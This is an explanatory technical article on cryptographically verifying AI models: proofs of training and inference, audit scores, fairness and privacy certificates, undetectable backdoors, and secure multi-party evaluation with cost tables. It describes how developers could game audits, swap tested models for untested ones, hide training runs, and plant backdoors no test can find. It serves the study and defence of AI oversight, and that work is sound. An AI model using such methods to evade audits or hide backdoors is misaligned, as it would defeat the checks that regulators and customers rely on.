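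Exceeding a limit on computing power is easier to detect, since it leaves traces throughout the run. A model larger than declared produces commitments of the wrong shape. Extra steps produce extra messages on the network, which the verifier can count. If a developer uses twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps contain examples that aren't in the committed dataset, and seven random checks have an over 99% chance of finding one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to enforce such a limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. Each proof could also carry a running total of operations and show that the total remains below the limit.

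### Runs that nobody declares

Even a perfect proof of every training step would cover only the run the developer declared. The developer might train a second model on other machines and never mention it. A proof of inference can show customers that they are using the declared model, but it can't show that the developer has no other models.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into two tasks. The first is checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and proofs of training would help with this. The second is checking that there are no undeclared uses, which means accounting for all the computing time in known data centres and making sure nobody has a hidden one.

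For a known data centre, the accounting can be simple in principle. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared runs account for 15 million, the developer has to explain the other 6.6 million. The chips may have been idle, broken or training another model. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computation the chips did, then repeating some of the declared work on chips that both sides trust. The sensor estimates have a margin of error, and a developer could try to hide a small secret run within it.

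Training in a hidden data centre is harder to detect, because a proof needs the prover's cooperation. A developer who trains a model there publishes no commitments and answers no challenges, and proofs about the declared run cannot reveal the hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest relying on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies instead, but describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

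## Which properties of a model can be proved, and what do they miss?

A developer who declares every training run and proves every step shows only how the weights were produced. The evaluator still needs to know how the model behaves, such as how often it is right, whether it treats people equally and whether it helps with dangerous requests. The developer can prove the answer to any such question that can be written as a program. A short program can compute a test score, but fairness needs a definition that people may dispute, and safety has no agreed definition.

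### A score on a named test

Peng and colleagues, in their survey, call the proof of a test score verifiable testing. Suppose a test has N questions with known correct answers. The prover claims to know weights W such that

- W matches the published commitment;
- the model with weights W answers exactly k of the N questions correctly.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for proving such claims. The prover makes a separate proof for each of the model's answers and can publish the proofs with the answers. Anyone can then count the correct answers, but can also calculate figures the developer never meant to publish. For instance, they might find that a face recogniser with a high overall score works much better for white men than for other people. The prover can instead add a proof that checks all the others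 and reveals only the total. This takes more computation, but it stops competitors from training a copy of the model on its answers. Both methods keep the weights secret but reveal the general architecture.

Each proof for an image classifier with 19,800 weights took 3.1 seconds. For a language model with 250,000 weights, proving a single token took 46 minutes, and the prover's file was 219 GB. At that speed, proving a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days. FlashProve, at 110 tokens per second, could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about two and a half hours, so the amount of computation is no longer the main obstacle to proving a score for the models it supports.

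The score applies only to the committed weights, and customers might get a different model. South and colleagues imagine a vendor who adjusts a model for safety at some cost in performance, publishes its safety results, and then serves the unadjusted version. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars emitted less during official tests than on the road. Proofs of inference against the same commitment would expose the swap, but not a single model that does well on the test and badly elsewhere. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to fit the test and then pass every check.

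### What 940 out of 1,000 means

Suppose the developer proves that the committed model correctly answers 940 of 1,000 test questions, and a second commitment fixes the test. What the evaluator can conclude about other questions depends on who chose these 1,000 and when the developer first saw them.

If the test was public before training, the evaluator can conclude very little from the score. Say the developer trained the model to answer 800 of the 1,000 questions, and the model gets 70% of unfamiliar questions right. It scores 800 + 0.7 × 200 = 940. The proof of that score is valid, but the model still gets 30% of unfamiliar questions wrong.

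*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed how large this difference can become. One model in the study passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but was right less than 30% of the time on new data of the same kind. Most of the experiments used decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, though early tests with neural networks also worked. Three of the nine published certification schemes reviewed were open to this kind of cheating. Three more would be if the auditor used a public test, which their papers suggest as an option.

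A developer who chooses the test can inflate the model's score without training on the questions. A model with 70% accuracy answers about 7,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, so the developer can build a 1,000-question test from 940 of those and 60 it gets wrong, and the model will score 94%. Picking the questions at random does not prevent this if the developer can do it repeatedly. A model with a true accuracy of 92% answers at least 940 questions correctly on about 1% of random tests of this length, so a developer who draws 100 tests and publishes the best result has a better than even chance of reporting 94% or more. Requiring a commitment to the test does not help either, because the developer can make the commitment after choosing the test.

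The result means much more if the evaluator draws the questions at random after the developer has committed to the weights, as Luck and colleagues recommend. As in zkLLMPoT, the developer then can't tune the model to the test. With n random questions, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.043, the formula gives about 5%. If the model scores 940 out of 1,000, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true accuracy lies between 89.7% and 98.3%. This range is wider than necessary because the formula holds for every possible accuracy. A calculation specific to scores near 94% gives a range of about 92% to 95%.

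Luck and colleagues use the formula to design pass-or-fail audits. Suppose the evaluator wants models with an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 questions and sets δ to 0.02. The evaluator then passes every model with a measured error rate of up to 7%. The probability that a model meeting the 5% target fails is below 0.001, and so is the probability that a model with a true error rate above 9% passes. A model with a true error rate between 5% and 9% could pass or fail. With 40,000 questions, the evaluator could halve δ and shrink that range to between 5% and 7%.

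"True accuracy" means accuracy on further questions from the same source. If the evaluator takes questions from medical exams but customers type in vague descriptions of their symptoms, the range does not apply to the customers' questions. The evaluator also needs new questions for the next version of the model, because the developer has seen the old ones. A developer who fails could submit slightly different models until one passes by luck, unless the evaluator limits attempts.

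### A guarantee around one input

A test covers a finite list of inputs. Some proofs cover infinitely many, provided that they are all close to one chosen input x₀. A classifier f is called locally robust at x₀ if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ε is a limit. A small change to the input then never changes the result.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a statement about fairness by ignoring sensitive features, such as sex, when measuring the distance between two people. Two loan applicants who differ only in sex are then at distance zero, so the model has to treat them alike. Each customer receives a certificate with the largest ε that the system can prove for them.

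Suppose a bank calculates 3a + 4b − 5g − 10, where a is income, b is savings, and g is 1 for foreign workers and 0 for everyone else. It approves the loan if the result is positive. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 3 scores 14 if g is 0 and 9 if g is 1. Dividing each score by 5, the length of the vector (3, 4), gives the distance to the nearest point where the decision changes, which is 2.8 if g is 0 and 1.8 if g is 1. The certificate is the smaller distance, 1.8. Every applicant whose income and savings are less than 1.8 away from this applicant's gets the same decision, foreign or not. For an applicant with a = 2 and b = 2, the scores are 4 and −1, so the decision depends on g and the bank can't issue a certificate.

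A neural network with ReLU activations divides its input space into many regions and follows a different linear formula in each. FairProof starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards until it reaches a point where the decision changes. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so Yadav and colleagues tested only tiny networks, the largest with two hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons. For a set of German loan applications, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and the proof was 43.5 KB. The weights stay secret, but the applicant learns the architecture and how many region boundaries the search examined.

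In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) proved local robustness for networks with up to 2.9 million weights. Their system, PANDA, calculates how far each neuron's value can move when the input changes by at most ε, rather than exploring regions. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, its value must lie between 0 and 1. PANDA uses CROWN, a more precise version of this idea that expresses the limits as linear functions of the original input.

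CROWN encloses the curve of each activation function between two straight lines. The prover must show that the upper line stays above the curve over a whole interval, which contains infinitely many points. For S-shaped curves such as the sigmoid, it is enough to check the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line, because the gap between line and curve must be smallest at one of these four points. The prover searches for good lines outside the proof and proves only that the chosen ones are valid, which saves a lot of computation.

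On one processor core, a proof for a network that reads handwritten digits took 226 seconds with ReLU and 334 seconds with tanh, another S-shaped curve. Checking the proof took 10 to 14 seconds. These runs used versions of the protocols that are not zero-knowledge, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that hiding the weights properly would multiply the proving time by a small constant. The proof covers the quantised network, and they tested whether rounding changes the outcome only by experiment.

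Within the proven distance, these guarantees are stronger than any test, but they don't show that the decision is right. A robust model can be consistently wrong, and a bank that turned down every applicant would get a perfect fairness certificate. A bank that ignored ethnicity but relied heavily on postcodes would also get one for applicants far enough from the cut-off, even if postcodes largely separated ethnic groups. With text, two sentences can also be close together as lists of numbers but mean different things.

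A missing certificate doesn't prove that the model is fragile, because CROWN can confirm many true claims of robustness but not all of them.

### Fairness between groups

A regulator is more likely to ask about groups than about one applicant. A common measure is the demographic parity gap,

|P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)|.

If a bank approves 60% of men and 55% of women, the gap in approval rates is 5 percentage points. Proving the size of this gap for a fixed list of people is open to the same objections as any other test score. Luck and colleagues trained models with a gap close to 0 on the auditor's data and close to 100 percentage points, the maximum, on new data.

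*FairZK* (2025) doesn't use the list. Instead, it calculates an upper bound on unfairness from the weights and some summary information about the inputs, and proves that the calculation is correct. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. This method gives the developer no test to prepare for, but somebody has to vouch for the summary information, and the bound can be much higher than the actual gap. Zhong and colleagues consider such bounds weaker than their own.

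OATH, a system by Olive Franzese and colleagues, instead checks answers that real customers have received. Luck and colleagues count it among the three schemes that resist the cheating they describe, though two members of their team helped develop OATH. The audits must continue as long as the model is in use, and the result covers only questions that customers have already asked.

These systems can prove that a model meets a fairness measure, but people have to choose the measure. Suppose 80% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B would repay a loan. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. To close this parity gap, the bank would have to refuse reliable borrowers in group A or accept unreliable ones in group B. People disagree about which of these models is fair.

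### What was missing from the training data

A writer may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her novel. Waiwitlikhit, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed a system called ZkAudit for such questions. The developer commits to the dataset D and the weights W and links them with a proof of training. An outsider can then propose any function F, and the developer publishes the result z with a proof that

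F(D, W) = z.

The data and weights stay secret, but the architecture and z do not. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated this for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Their examples included audits for copyright and censorship.

For exact copies, F can be simple. The developer hashes every file in the dataset, sorts the hashes and puts them in a Merkle tree. Suppose the sorted hashes are 12, 35, 58 and 90, and the hash of the novel is 41. The developer opens the second and third entries, 35 and 58. Since they are neighbours in a sorted list, 41 cannot be in it. The developer also has to prove once that the list is sorted and complete.

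Changing a single comma in the novel gives it a different hash, so this proof misses even slightly altered copies. The writer could ask for a similarity measure instead, such as the longest passage that any file shares with the novel. That would catch a copy with a changed comma, but probably not a translation or a detailed summary. The dataset might also contain text written by another model that did train on the novel. Stricter measures catch more of these cases, but they also flag more innocent files, such as reviews that quote the book. The writer wants to know whether the model benefited from her work, and a proof that the novel is not in the dataset doesn't establish that.

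The answer also depends on an accompanying proof of training, because without one the developer could commit to a clean dataset that it never used.

### Private training

Patients whose records end up in a training set have a different worry, namely that someone could extract the records from the model. Differential privacy limits this risk. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set R of possible results,

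P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ R) + δ.

If ε is small, the trained model looks almost the same with or without any one patient's record, so an attacker can learn little about that record. (This ε is unrelated to the distance in the fairness certificates.) The usual method limits how much each example can change the weights in a training step and then adds random noise.

Outsiders can't tell from the finished weights whether the developer added enough noise, and a developer has a reason to add too little because noise makes the model less accurate. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) built Confidential-DPproof to prove that the developer followed the method, including adding the noise, while hiding the data and the weights. Their model reached 91% accuracy on a standard set of small images with ε = 0.55, and the process took about 100 hours.

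The definition protects individual records, so it gives weaker protection to a patient who has several. With ε = 0.55, one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.7, apart from the small allowance δ. For a patient with ten records in the dataset, that limit rises to e^5.5, or about 245. Luck and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer can exploit the difference between records and people and still produce a valid proof. They suggest that each person could sign their record with a personal key, so that the developer can prove that no key occurs twice, but they leave open how to do this efficiently.

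### Why nobody has a formula for "safe"

For a safe language model, the obvious statement would be

H(x, f(x)) = 0 for every prompt x,

where H is a program that returns 1 if the reply is harmful. Writing H is the first difficulty. The same explanation of how a poison works may be harmless for a nurse and dangerous for somebody planning a murder, and the prompt may not reveal who is asking. A user can also split a dangerous task into parts whose answers are all harmless. In practice H would be another neural network that imitates human judgements, and the proof would show only that this network found no harm.

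The second difficulty is that the property must hold for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, so no one can test them all. Methods like CROWN cover infinitely many inputs at once, but only those near one starting point. Zhong and colleagues note that deciding local robustness in every case is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected.

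"Aligned" is even harder to express as a formula. People who use the word usually mean that a model pursues the goals its developers or users intended, including in untested situations. A formula would have to identify a goal in billions of weights and compare it with what those people intended, and researchers have no accepted way to do either.

Developers can prove narrower statements, for example that a committed model refused 990 of 1,000 randomly drawn dangerous requests according to a committed classifier. If the classifier misses one harmful reply in five, there may be more harmful replies than the ten it found. A model that refuses everything would also score very well, so the evaluator should also ask for a score on harmless requests. South and colleagues write that a proof of an evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. They suggest that developers could prove the results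 of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but the largest language model in their own experiments had 250,000 weights.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tests also have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) examines it by studying backdoors that respond to a secret feature, which whoever planted the backdoor can add to any input.

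Their first result applies to any classifier and to testers who see only its answers. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can make a second version that contains a backdoor, and no efficient tester can find an input on which the two versions differ, because finding one would be as hard as forging a signature. The backdoored version therefore gets the same score on any test an outsider could devise.

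The second result is that, for certain simple kinds of network, even testers who also have the weights and the training data can't tell a clean model from one with a backdoor, assuming that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard. The developer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Neither result shows that anyone has done this to a commercial language model, and the second has not been proved for transformers.

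Evaluators who check proofs without seeing the weights are not limited to the first kind of test, because a developer can also prove the result of a test that inspects the weights, as in ZkAudit. The second result shows that for some networks even a test that inspects the weights would not be enough.

A PANDA proof would rule out any backdoor that works by changing one particular input by less than ε. This is consistent with some backdoors being undetectable, because where such a backdoor is undetectable, no efficient method can certify even the clean network at that distance. A method that could would succeed on the clean network and fail on the backdoored one, and so tell them apart. The evaluator would therefore get no certificate for either network and learn nothing about which one to trust.

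### How far random tests and proofs of training help

Drawing random tests after the commitment prevents the developer from tailoring the model to the questions. These tests measure average behaviour well, but they are no use against a backdoor of this kind, because a random question is about as likely to contain the secret feature as a random guess is to be a valid signature. Like spot checks, they also reveal little about very rare behaviour.

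A proof of training that covers every step rules out weights the developer altered by hand. It can also prevent tampering with the random numbers if neither side can choose them alone. The developer commits to one random number, the evaluator then announces another, and the training program uses their sum as its seed. This would block the method in the second result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, which depends on choosing the random numbers.

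Even with a proof of training, the developer still chooses the data. Luck and colleagues stress that such a proof would not stop the cheating they found, because their developer trains the model correctly on data prepared for the purpose. Common statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not reveal the cheating. The evaluator would need evidence of where the data came from. For a medical classifier, this could conceivably be signatures from the hospitals that supplied the records. For a language model trained on much of the web, a signature would show who published a page, but the developer could have published some of the pages itself.

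Even an honest developer with unobjectionable data may produce a model that behaves badly, because nobody can predict from the data everything a large model will learn. Proving every step of a large training run still takes far too much computation, so the evaluator will have to rely mainly on tests. In the procedure that Luck and colleagues recommend, the evaluator sends the test questions to the developer, who can use them to train the next model. Experts need a long time to write good questions about dangerous abilities, so an evaluator would much rather test the model without revealing the questions.

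## How can two parties test a secret model on secret inputs?

The evaluator wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants to keep its weights secret, but both want to know the score. They can use secure multi-party computation to run the model together on numbers that neither can read. A proof of inference would not keep the questions secret, because the developer has to see a question to prove the model's answer to it.

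The parties should also keep the model's answers hidden. An evaluator who saw them could use them to train a copy of the model, and a developer who saw them could guess many of the questions. So the parties also compare the hidden answers with a hidden answer key and reveal only the total score, such as 940 out of 1,000. Marking multiple-choice answers this way adds little work, but free-text answers need another model as a judge, which the parties would have to run in the same protected way.

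### Secret sharing

To share a number, its owner splits it into two parts that add up to it and gives one part away. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101 and one of the weights is 7. The developer picks a random number, 60, keeps it, and sends the evaluator 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which equals 7 modulo 101. The evaluator splits the input 3 into 90 and 14, sends the developer 90 and keeps 14.

The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from 48, because every weight from 0 to 100 fits that number equally well. If the weight were 20, for example, the developer's part would be 73 instead of 60, and the developer was equally likely to pick either number.

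Adding shared numbers takes little computation and no messages between the two parties. To add 7 and 3, working modulo 101, the developer computes 60 + 90 = 49 and the evaluator computes 48 + 14 = 62. These are shares of the right answer, since 49 + 62 = 111 = 10. To multiply a shared number by a public one, each party multiplies its own share by the public number, again without exchanging messages.

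### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder because some terms combine numbers from different parties, such as 60 × 14 and 48 × 90 in the product (60 + 48) × (90 + 14). Donald Beaver's solution, from 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. A Beaver triple is two random numbers a and b and their product c. Neither party knows these numbers, but each has a part of all three.

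| Number | Value | Developer's part | Evaluator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 60 | 48 |
| Input x | 3 | 90 | 14 |
| a | 5 | 33 | 73 |
| b | 2 | 50 | 53 |
| c = ab | 10 | 20 | 91 |

The multiplication goes as follows:

1. Each party subtracts its part of a from its part of w. The developer gets 27 and the evaluator gets 76. They exchange these numbers and add them, which gives d = w − a = 2.
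2. They do the same with x and b. Their results are 40 and 62, which gives e = x − b = 1.
3. Each party computes c + db + ea from its own parts, and the developer also adds de. The developer gets 20 + 100 + 33 + 2 = 155 = 54. The evaluator gets 91 + 106 + 73 = 270 = 68.

The two results add up to the product, since 54 + 68 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101. The method works because c = ab, so wx = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de.

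The evaluator sees that w − a is 2, but can't learn anything about w from this as long as a is random and secret. The parties must therefore use each triple only once. If they reused this triple for a weight of 9, they would open the number 4, and the evaluator would know that the second weight is 2 larger than the first.

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes two ways to make the triples, using either a trusted dealer or a setup protocol between the parties. Both can be done before the first question arrives. If the dealer secretly told the evaluator that a is 5, the evaluator could work out the weight, so neither party may control the dealer.

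### Why comparisons and softmax dominate

Every multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages, but they can send the messages for many multiplications together. A whole matrix product therefore takes only one round of communication, although the amount of data grows with the size of the matrices.

The other functions in a transformer need many rounds. Das, Azad and Saxena audited 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) and report that softmax, normalisation and activation functions take up most of the running time, as they do in zero-knowledge proofs.

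ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, and neither party can tell that from its own part. Suppose the parties add modulo 101, and the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for −50 to −1. The parts 60 and 48 then add up to 7, but 60 and 38 add up to 98, which stands for −3. The developer holds 60 in both cases. The parties have to work out the sign together from the binary digits of their parts, in steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. Softmax needs comparisons, exponentials and a division.

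Speed depends heavily on the connection's delay. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each layer takes 50 rounds. The 1,600 rounds add 0.08 seconds per token if each round is delayed by 0.05 milliseconds, as in a data centre, and 96 seconds if the delay is 60 milliseconds, as between distant cities.

Many designers avoid some of this work by changing the model. Of the 62 systems, 40 approximate its functions, for example by replacing softmax with polynomials, and another 14 modify the model itself. Only seven run the original model exactly. As with the approximations in some proof systems, the evaluator should check that these changes do not affect the score.

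### Garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption

Garbled circuits, which grew out of Yao's work in the 1980s, avoid the many rounds of communication. One party writes the computation as a circuit of simple gates on binary digits. For each wire it picks two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and for each gate it encrypts the correct output label under each pair of input labels. The other party receives one label for each input wire, through a protocol that doesn't reveal which digit it asked for. With these labels it can decrypt exactly one encrypted label per gate and compute the result without learning the intermediate values. The main problem is the amount of data. A modern garbled circuit needs about 32 bytes for each AND gate, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 1,000 such gates. A model that performs 7 billion multiplications per token would need about 224 TB per token.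 Garbled circuits are therefore better suited to comparisons than to matrix products.

With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts a question, the developer runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the evaluator decrypts the result. The two exchange no other messages, so a slow connection matters less, but the developer has to do far more computation. Each encrypted number contains some random noise, which grows with every multiplication, and the developer has to run a computationally heavy refreshing step before the noise makes the result impossible to decrypt correctly. Most schemes also support only addition and multiplication, so the developer has to replace softmax with a polynomial approximation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called THOR, which takes about ten minutes to run one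 pass of a model with 110 million weights over 128 tokens, even with a graphics chip. Hybrid systems therefore use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and multi-party protocols for the rest.

### Parties who cheat

Security in these protocols depends on what the parties might do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also send false messages. Of the 62 systems in the audit by Das and colleagues, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties and only four protect against malicious ones. The other three are unclear.

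The weaker assumption is a poor fit for a test that decides whether a developer may sell its model. Suppose the model got 880 of 1,000 questions right. In the basic protocol, the developer could add 60 to its part of the hidden total without the evaluator noticing, and the parties would then reveal a score of 940.

A common defence attaches a tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, and each party has only a part of the key. With a key of 10, the number 21 has the tag 210, which is 8 modulo 101. A party that changes the 21 to 22 must also raise the tag by 10, but it doesn't know the key and has to guess. About one guess in a hundred succeeds with this modulus, but the chance is negligible in a large field. The parties now have to handle at least twice as many numbers and check that the triples are correct.

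Some older protocols defend against cheating by only one side. Muse (2021) and SIMC (2022) protect the model's owner against a dishonest client, and Fusion (2023) protects the client against a dishonest server. In a safety test, both sides have a motive to cheat, since the evaluator might try to extract the weights and the developer might falsify the score. All the speeds in the following table assume that nobody sends false messages.

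### What private inference costs

According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA (2023) was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights in this way. It took about five minutes per token. PUMA splits the data among three parties, and no two of them may combine their parts. In an evaluation, the third party could be an organization that each side trusts not to help the other.

SIGMA (2024) is much faster because it uses graphics chips and a technique called function secret sharing. A dealer gives each party a key for each comparison or similar operation. The parties then apply the operation to masked numbers largely on their own, which removes many rounds of messages. But each key works only once, and the keys for a single pass through the model take up hundreds of gigabytes.

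Das and colleagues collected most of the figures in the table from the original papers, without rerunning the systems. The last row is a new measurement by Pal and colleagues. Dashes mark missing figures.

| System | Parties | Weights | Hardware or network | Time per token | Traffic per token | What the time leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | three | 7 billion | local network, 20 Gbit/s | 164 s | 2.1 GB | reading the prompt |
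| SIGMA (2024) | two and a dealer | 7 to 13 billion | graphics chips, 9.4 Gbit/s | 23 to 38 s | 12 to 19 GB | 255 to 419 GB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | two | 7 billion | ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB | – |
| NEXUS (2025), 32 questions together | two | between 7 and 13 billion | four A100 chips | 52 s | – | – |
| NEXUS (2025), one question | two | same | same | about 28 min | – | – |
| SIGMA, run again (2026) | two and a dealer | 7 billion | A100 chip, 9.4 Gbit/s | 22.1 s | – | probably the keys |

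SIGMA's lead shrinks if one counts the time to send its keys. Sending all 255 GB over its network takes more than three and a half minutes, though the dealer can do this in advance. BumbleBee is far slower, but it needs no dealer or other third party, and its reported time covers the whole protocol. NEXUS, which uses homomorphic encryption, is competitive only when the evaluator sends many questions at once, which is possible with a test of 1,000 questions.

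In their audit, Das and colleagues warn against ranking the systems too precisely. They compared all 1,891 possible pairs and found only one with directly comparable published results, in which one team had deliberately reimplemented the other's system. Every reported speedup also involved some change besides a better protocol, such as a simpler model or newer hardware.

Progress since SIGMA has been modest for large models. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduces SIGMA's running time by 25.7% and its key size by about 24%, but on BERT-large, a text-analysis model with only roughly 340 million weights. According to Das and colleagues, the record for a conventional model run under full protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. CryptoMoE handles a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, but each token uses only about 2.8 billion of them. FLUTE reaches 70 billion by encrypting only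 part of the computation.

Das and colleagues also estimated the time per token for larger models, by extending the measured trends:

| Method | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights | Data per token at 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 115 s | 384 s | 188 GB, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA | 27 min | 2.6 hours | 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | 2.3 hours | 13 hours | 43 GB |
| NEXUS, 32 questions together | 7.6 min | 44 min | – |

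An unprotected model with 70 billion weights generates a token in tens of milliseconds, so secure computation at that size is between 1,000 and 100,000 times slower. Faster chips would not remove all of this overhead, because sending the data for one token over an ordinary 100 Mbit/s connection would take between 24 and 77 minutes.

These figures give a rough estimate of how long a private test would take. With 1,000 multiple-choice questions and one token per answer, testing the 7-billion-weight model would take about six hours with SIGMA, plus 255 TB of keys, or almost ten days with BumbleBee. For a model with 405 billion weights, SIGMA would need more than four days and 4,900 TB of keys. If each answer had 100 tokens, testing the larger model would take well over a year on one pair of machines. The parties could use more machines, but they would still have to move all the data, and protection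 against cheating would add further overhead. So a private multiple-choice test of a small model is already practical if the parties can wait hours or days, but a long conversation with a very large model is not. Trusted hardware can run private tests with far less overhead if both sides trust its manufacturer. Pal and colleagues say it typically slows language models by only 5 to 10%.

### Tying the test to the committed weights

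Even a perfectly secure protocol doesn't stop the developer from entering a cautious model for the test and selling a different one.

The parties can fix this by checking the weights against the published commitment inside the protocol. The developer enters the weights and the random string behind the commitment, the parties jointly compute the hash, and the protocol releases the score only if the hash matches the commitment. Proofs of inference against the same commitment can then show customers that they are using the model that was tested.

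Computing an ordinary hash this way would take a great deal of processing and data. SHA-256, a common hash function, needs about 22,600 AND gates for every 64 bytes, so hashing 7 billion weights of two bytes each would take about 5 trillion gates. These gates would take up roughly 160 TB in a garbled circuit, though the parties would need to compute the hash only once per test.

A polynomial commitment makes the check much more efficient. As in the earlier matrix example, the evaluator picks a random point, and the developer proves the value of the weights' extension at that point. This value is a sum of all the weights, each multiplied by a number both parties know, and secret sharing adds almost no overhead to such sums.

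Suppose the developer committed to the weights 7 and 4, and the evaluator picks the point 4, for which the multipliers are −3 and 4. Working modulo 101, the committed value is −3 × 7 + 4 × 4 = −5 ≡ 96. The developer split the 7 into 60 + 48 and the 4 into 30 + 75, keeping the first share of each and giving the evaluator the second. The developer computes −3 × 60 + 4 × 30 = −60 ≡ 41 from its shares, and the evaluator computes −3 × 48 + 4 × 75 = 156 ≡ 55. These add up to 96, which matches the committed value. If the developer had entered an 8 in place of the 7, the sum would have been 93.

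For a model with 7 billion weights, each party performs about 7 billion multiplications, roughly as many as an ordinary run needs for one token, and the parties exchange hardly any data. The developer also has to prove that the value matches the commitment. Both values need masking because they reveal a little about the weights. The check also needs the tags described above, to prevent the developer from lying about its part of the sum.

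Fast private-inference systems often compute modulo a power of two, such as 2^64, while a polynomial commitment like the one in zkLLM works modulo a prime near 2^256. The parties would also have to convert between the two, or run the whole model with much larger numbers. None of the systems in the cost table includes such a check, so their times don't cover it.

### Hiding known questions among the secret ones

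The evaluator could also catch a false model by mixing in questions with known answers. The developer cannot read the questions, so it does not know which answers the evaluator will check. Pal and colleagues used this idea to verify ordinary inference. In their setting, the model is public and a customer suspects that the provider is running a cheaper one.

Their first protocol works as follows:

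1. A trusted party runs the real model on many short sequences of three tokens and publishes the scores it gives to every possible next token.
2. The customer picks one of these sequences and hides its tokens at random positions in the prompt. The customer also sets the attention so that the hidden tokens and the real prompt do not affect each other.
3. The provider runs the model under a privacy protocol, without being able to read any of the tokens.
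4. The customer compares the scores for the hidden tokens with the published ones.

The scores clearly distinguished the original model from altered copies. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between two sets of scores. The total was at most 10.9 when they reran the same model with different batch sizes, but at least 3,499 for a copy quantised to eight bits and at least 471 for a model fine-tuned for a single step. The check therefore catches quantised copies, which the text classifiers tested by Cai and colleagues could not tell from the original.

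But the provider can still skip some of the work. In secret-sharing protocols, it can count the tokens but not read them. If a prompt has 128 real tokens and three hidden ones, and the provider leaves one out, it goes undetected with probability 128/131, or about 98%.

The second protocol closes this gap by marking every token. The customer picks one of 100 hidden patterns and adds it to the numbers that represent the prompt. A small trained program then tries to recognise the pattern in the model's output at each position. A provider who skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with a 1% chance of success. In tests on a model with 1 billion weights, the marks did not worsen the model's predictions, and the program recognised the right pattern about 99% of the time.

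The customer accepts a run only if the program recognises the pattern at every position. With 99% accuracy at each position, an honest provider would pass with 128 tokens only 28% of the time (0.99^128) if errors at different positions were independent. The errors may well be related, since the customer uses the same pattern for the whole prompt. The customer could tolerate a few errors, but a dishonest provider could then skip a few tokens.

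The guarantee is therefore only statistical, unlike a zero-knowledge proof's. It also requires that the parties running the privacy protocol do not all collude, and that a trusted party prepares the published scores and the recognition program. If the model is secret, outsiders can't compute the scores, so the developer would have to publish them with a proof that they match its commitment. The scores would also reveal something about the weights. Pal and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof for the scores, but to ensure that whoever prepared them was honest.

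### Is private inference faster than a proof?

Pal and colleagues compared their second protocol, running on SIGMA, with zkLLM on the same type of chip. For one pass of Llama-2-7B over a 128-token prompt, their protocol took 22.1 seconds and zkLLM took 369.7. For a 100-token answer, the times were 2,260 and 35,860 seconds. They describe their method as about 15 times faster.

Pal and colleagues report almost the same time, 22.2 seconds, for a slow connection of 305 Mbit/s. But according to the audit, SIGMA exchanges at least 12 GB per pass for models of this size, which would take over five minutes on such a connection, or half that if equal amounts travel in both directions at once. The reported time may account for sending only the small amount of data that verification adds. If so, most of the advantage over zkLLM disappears when the parties are far apart.

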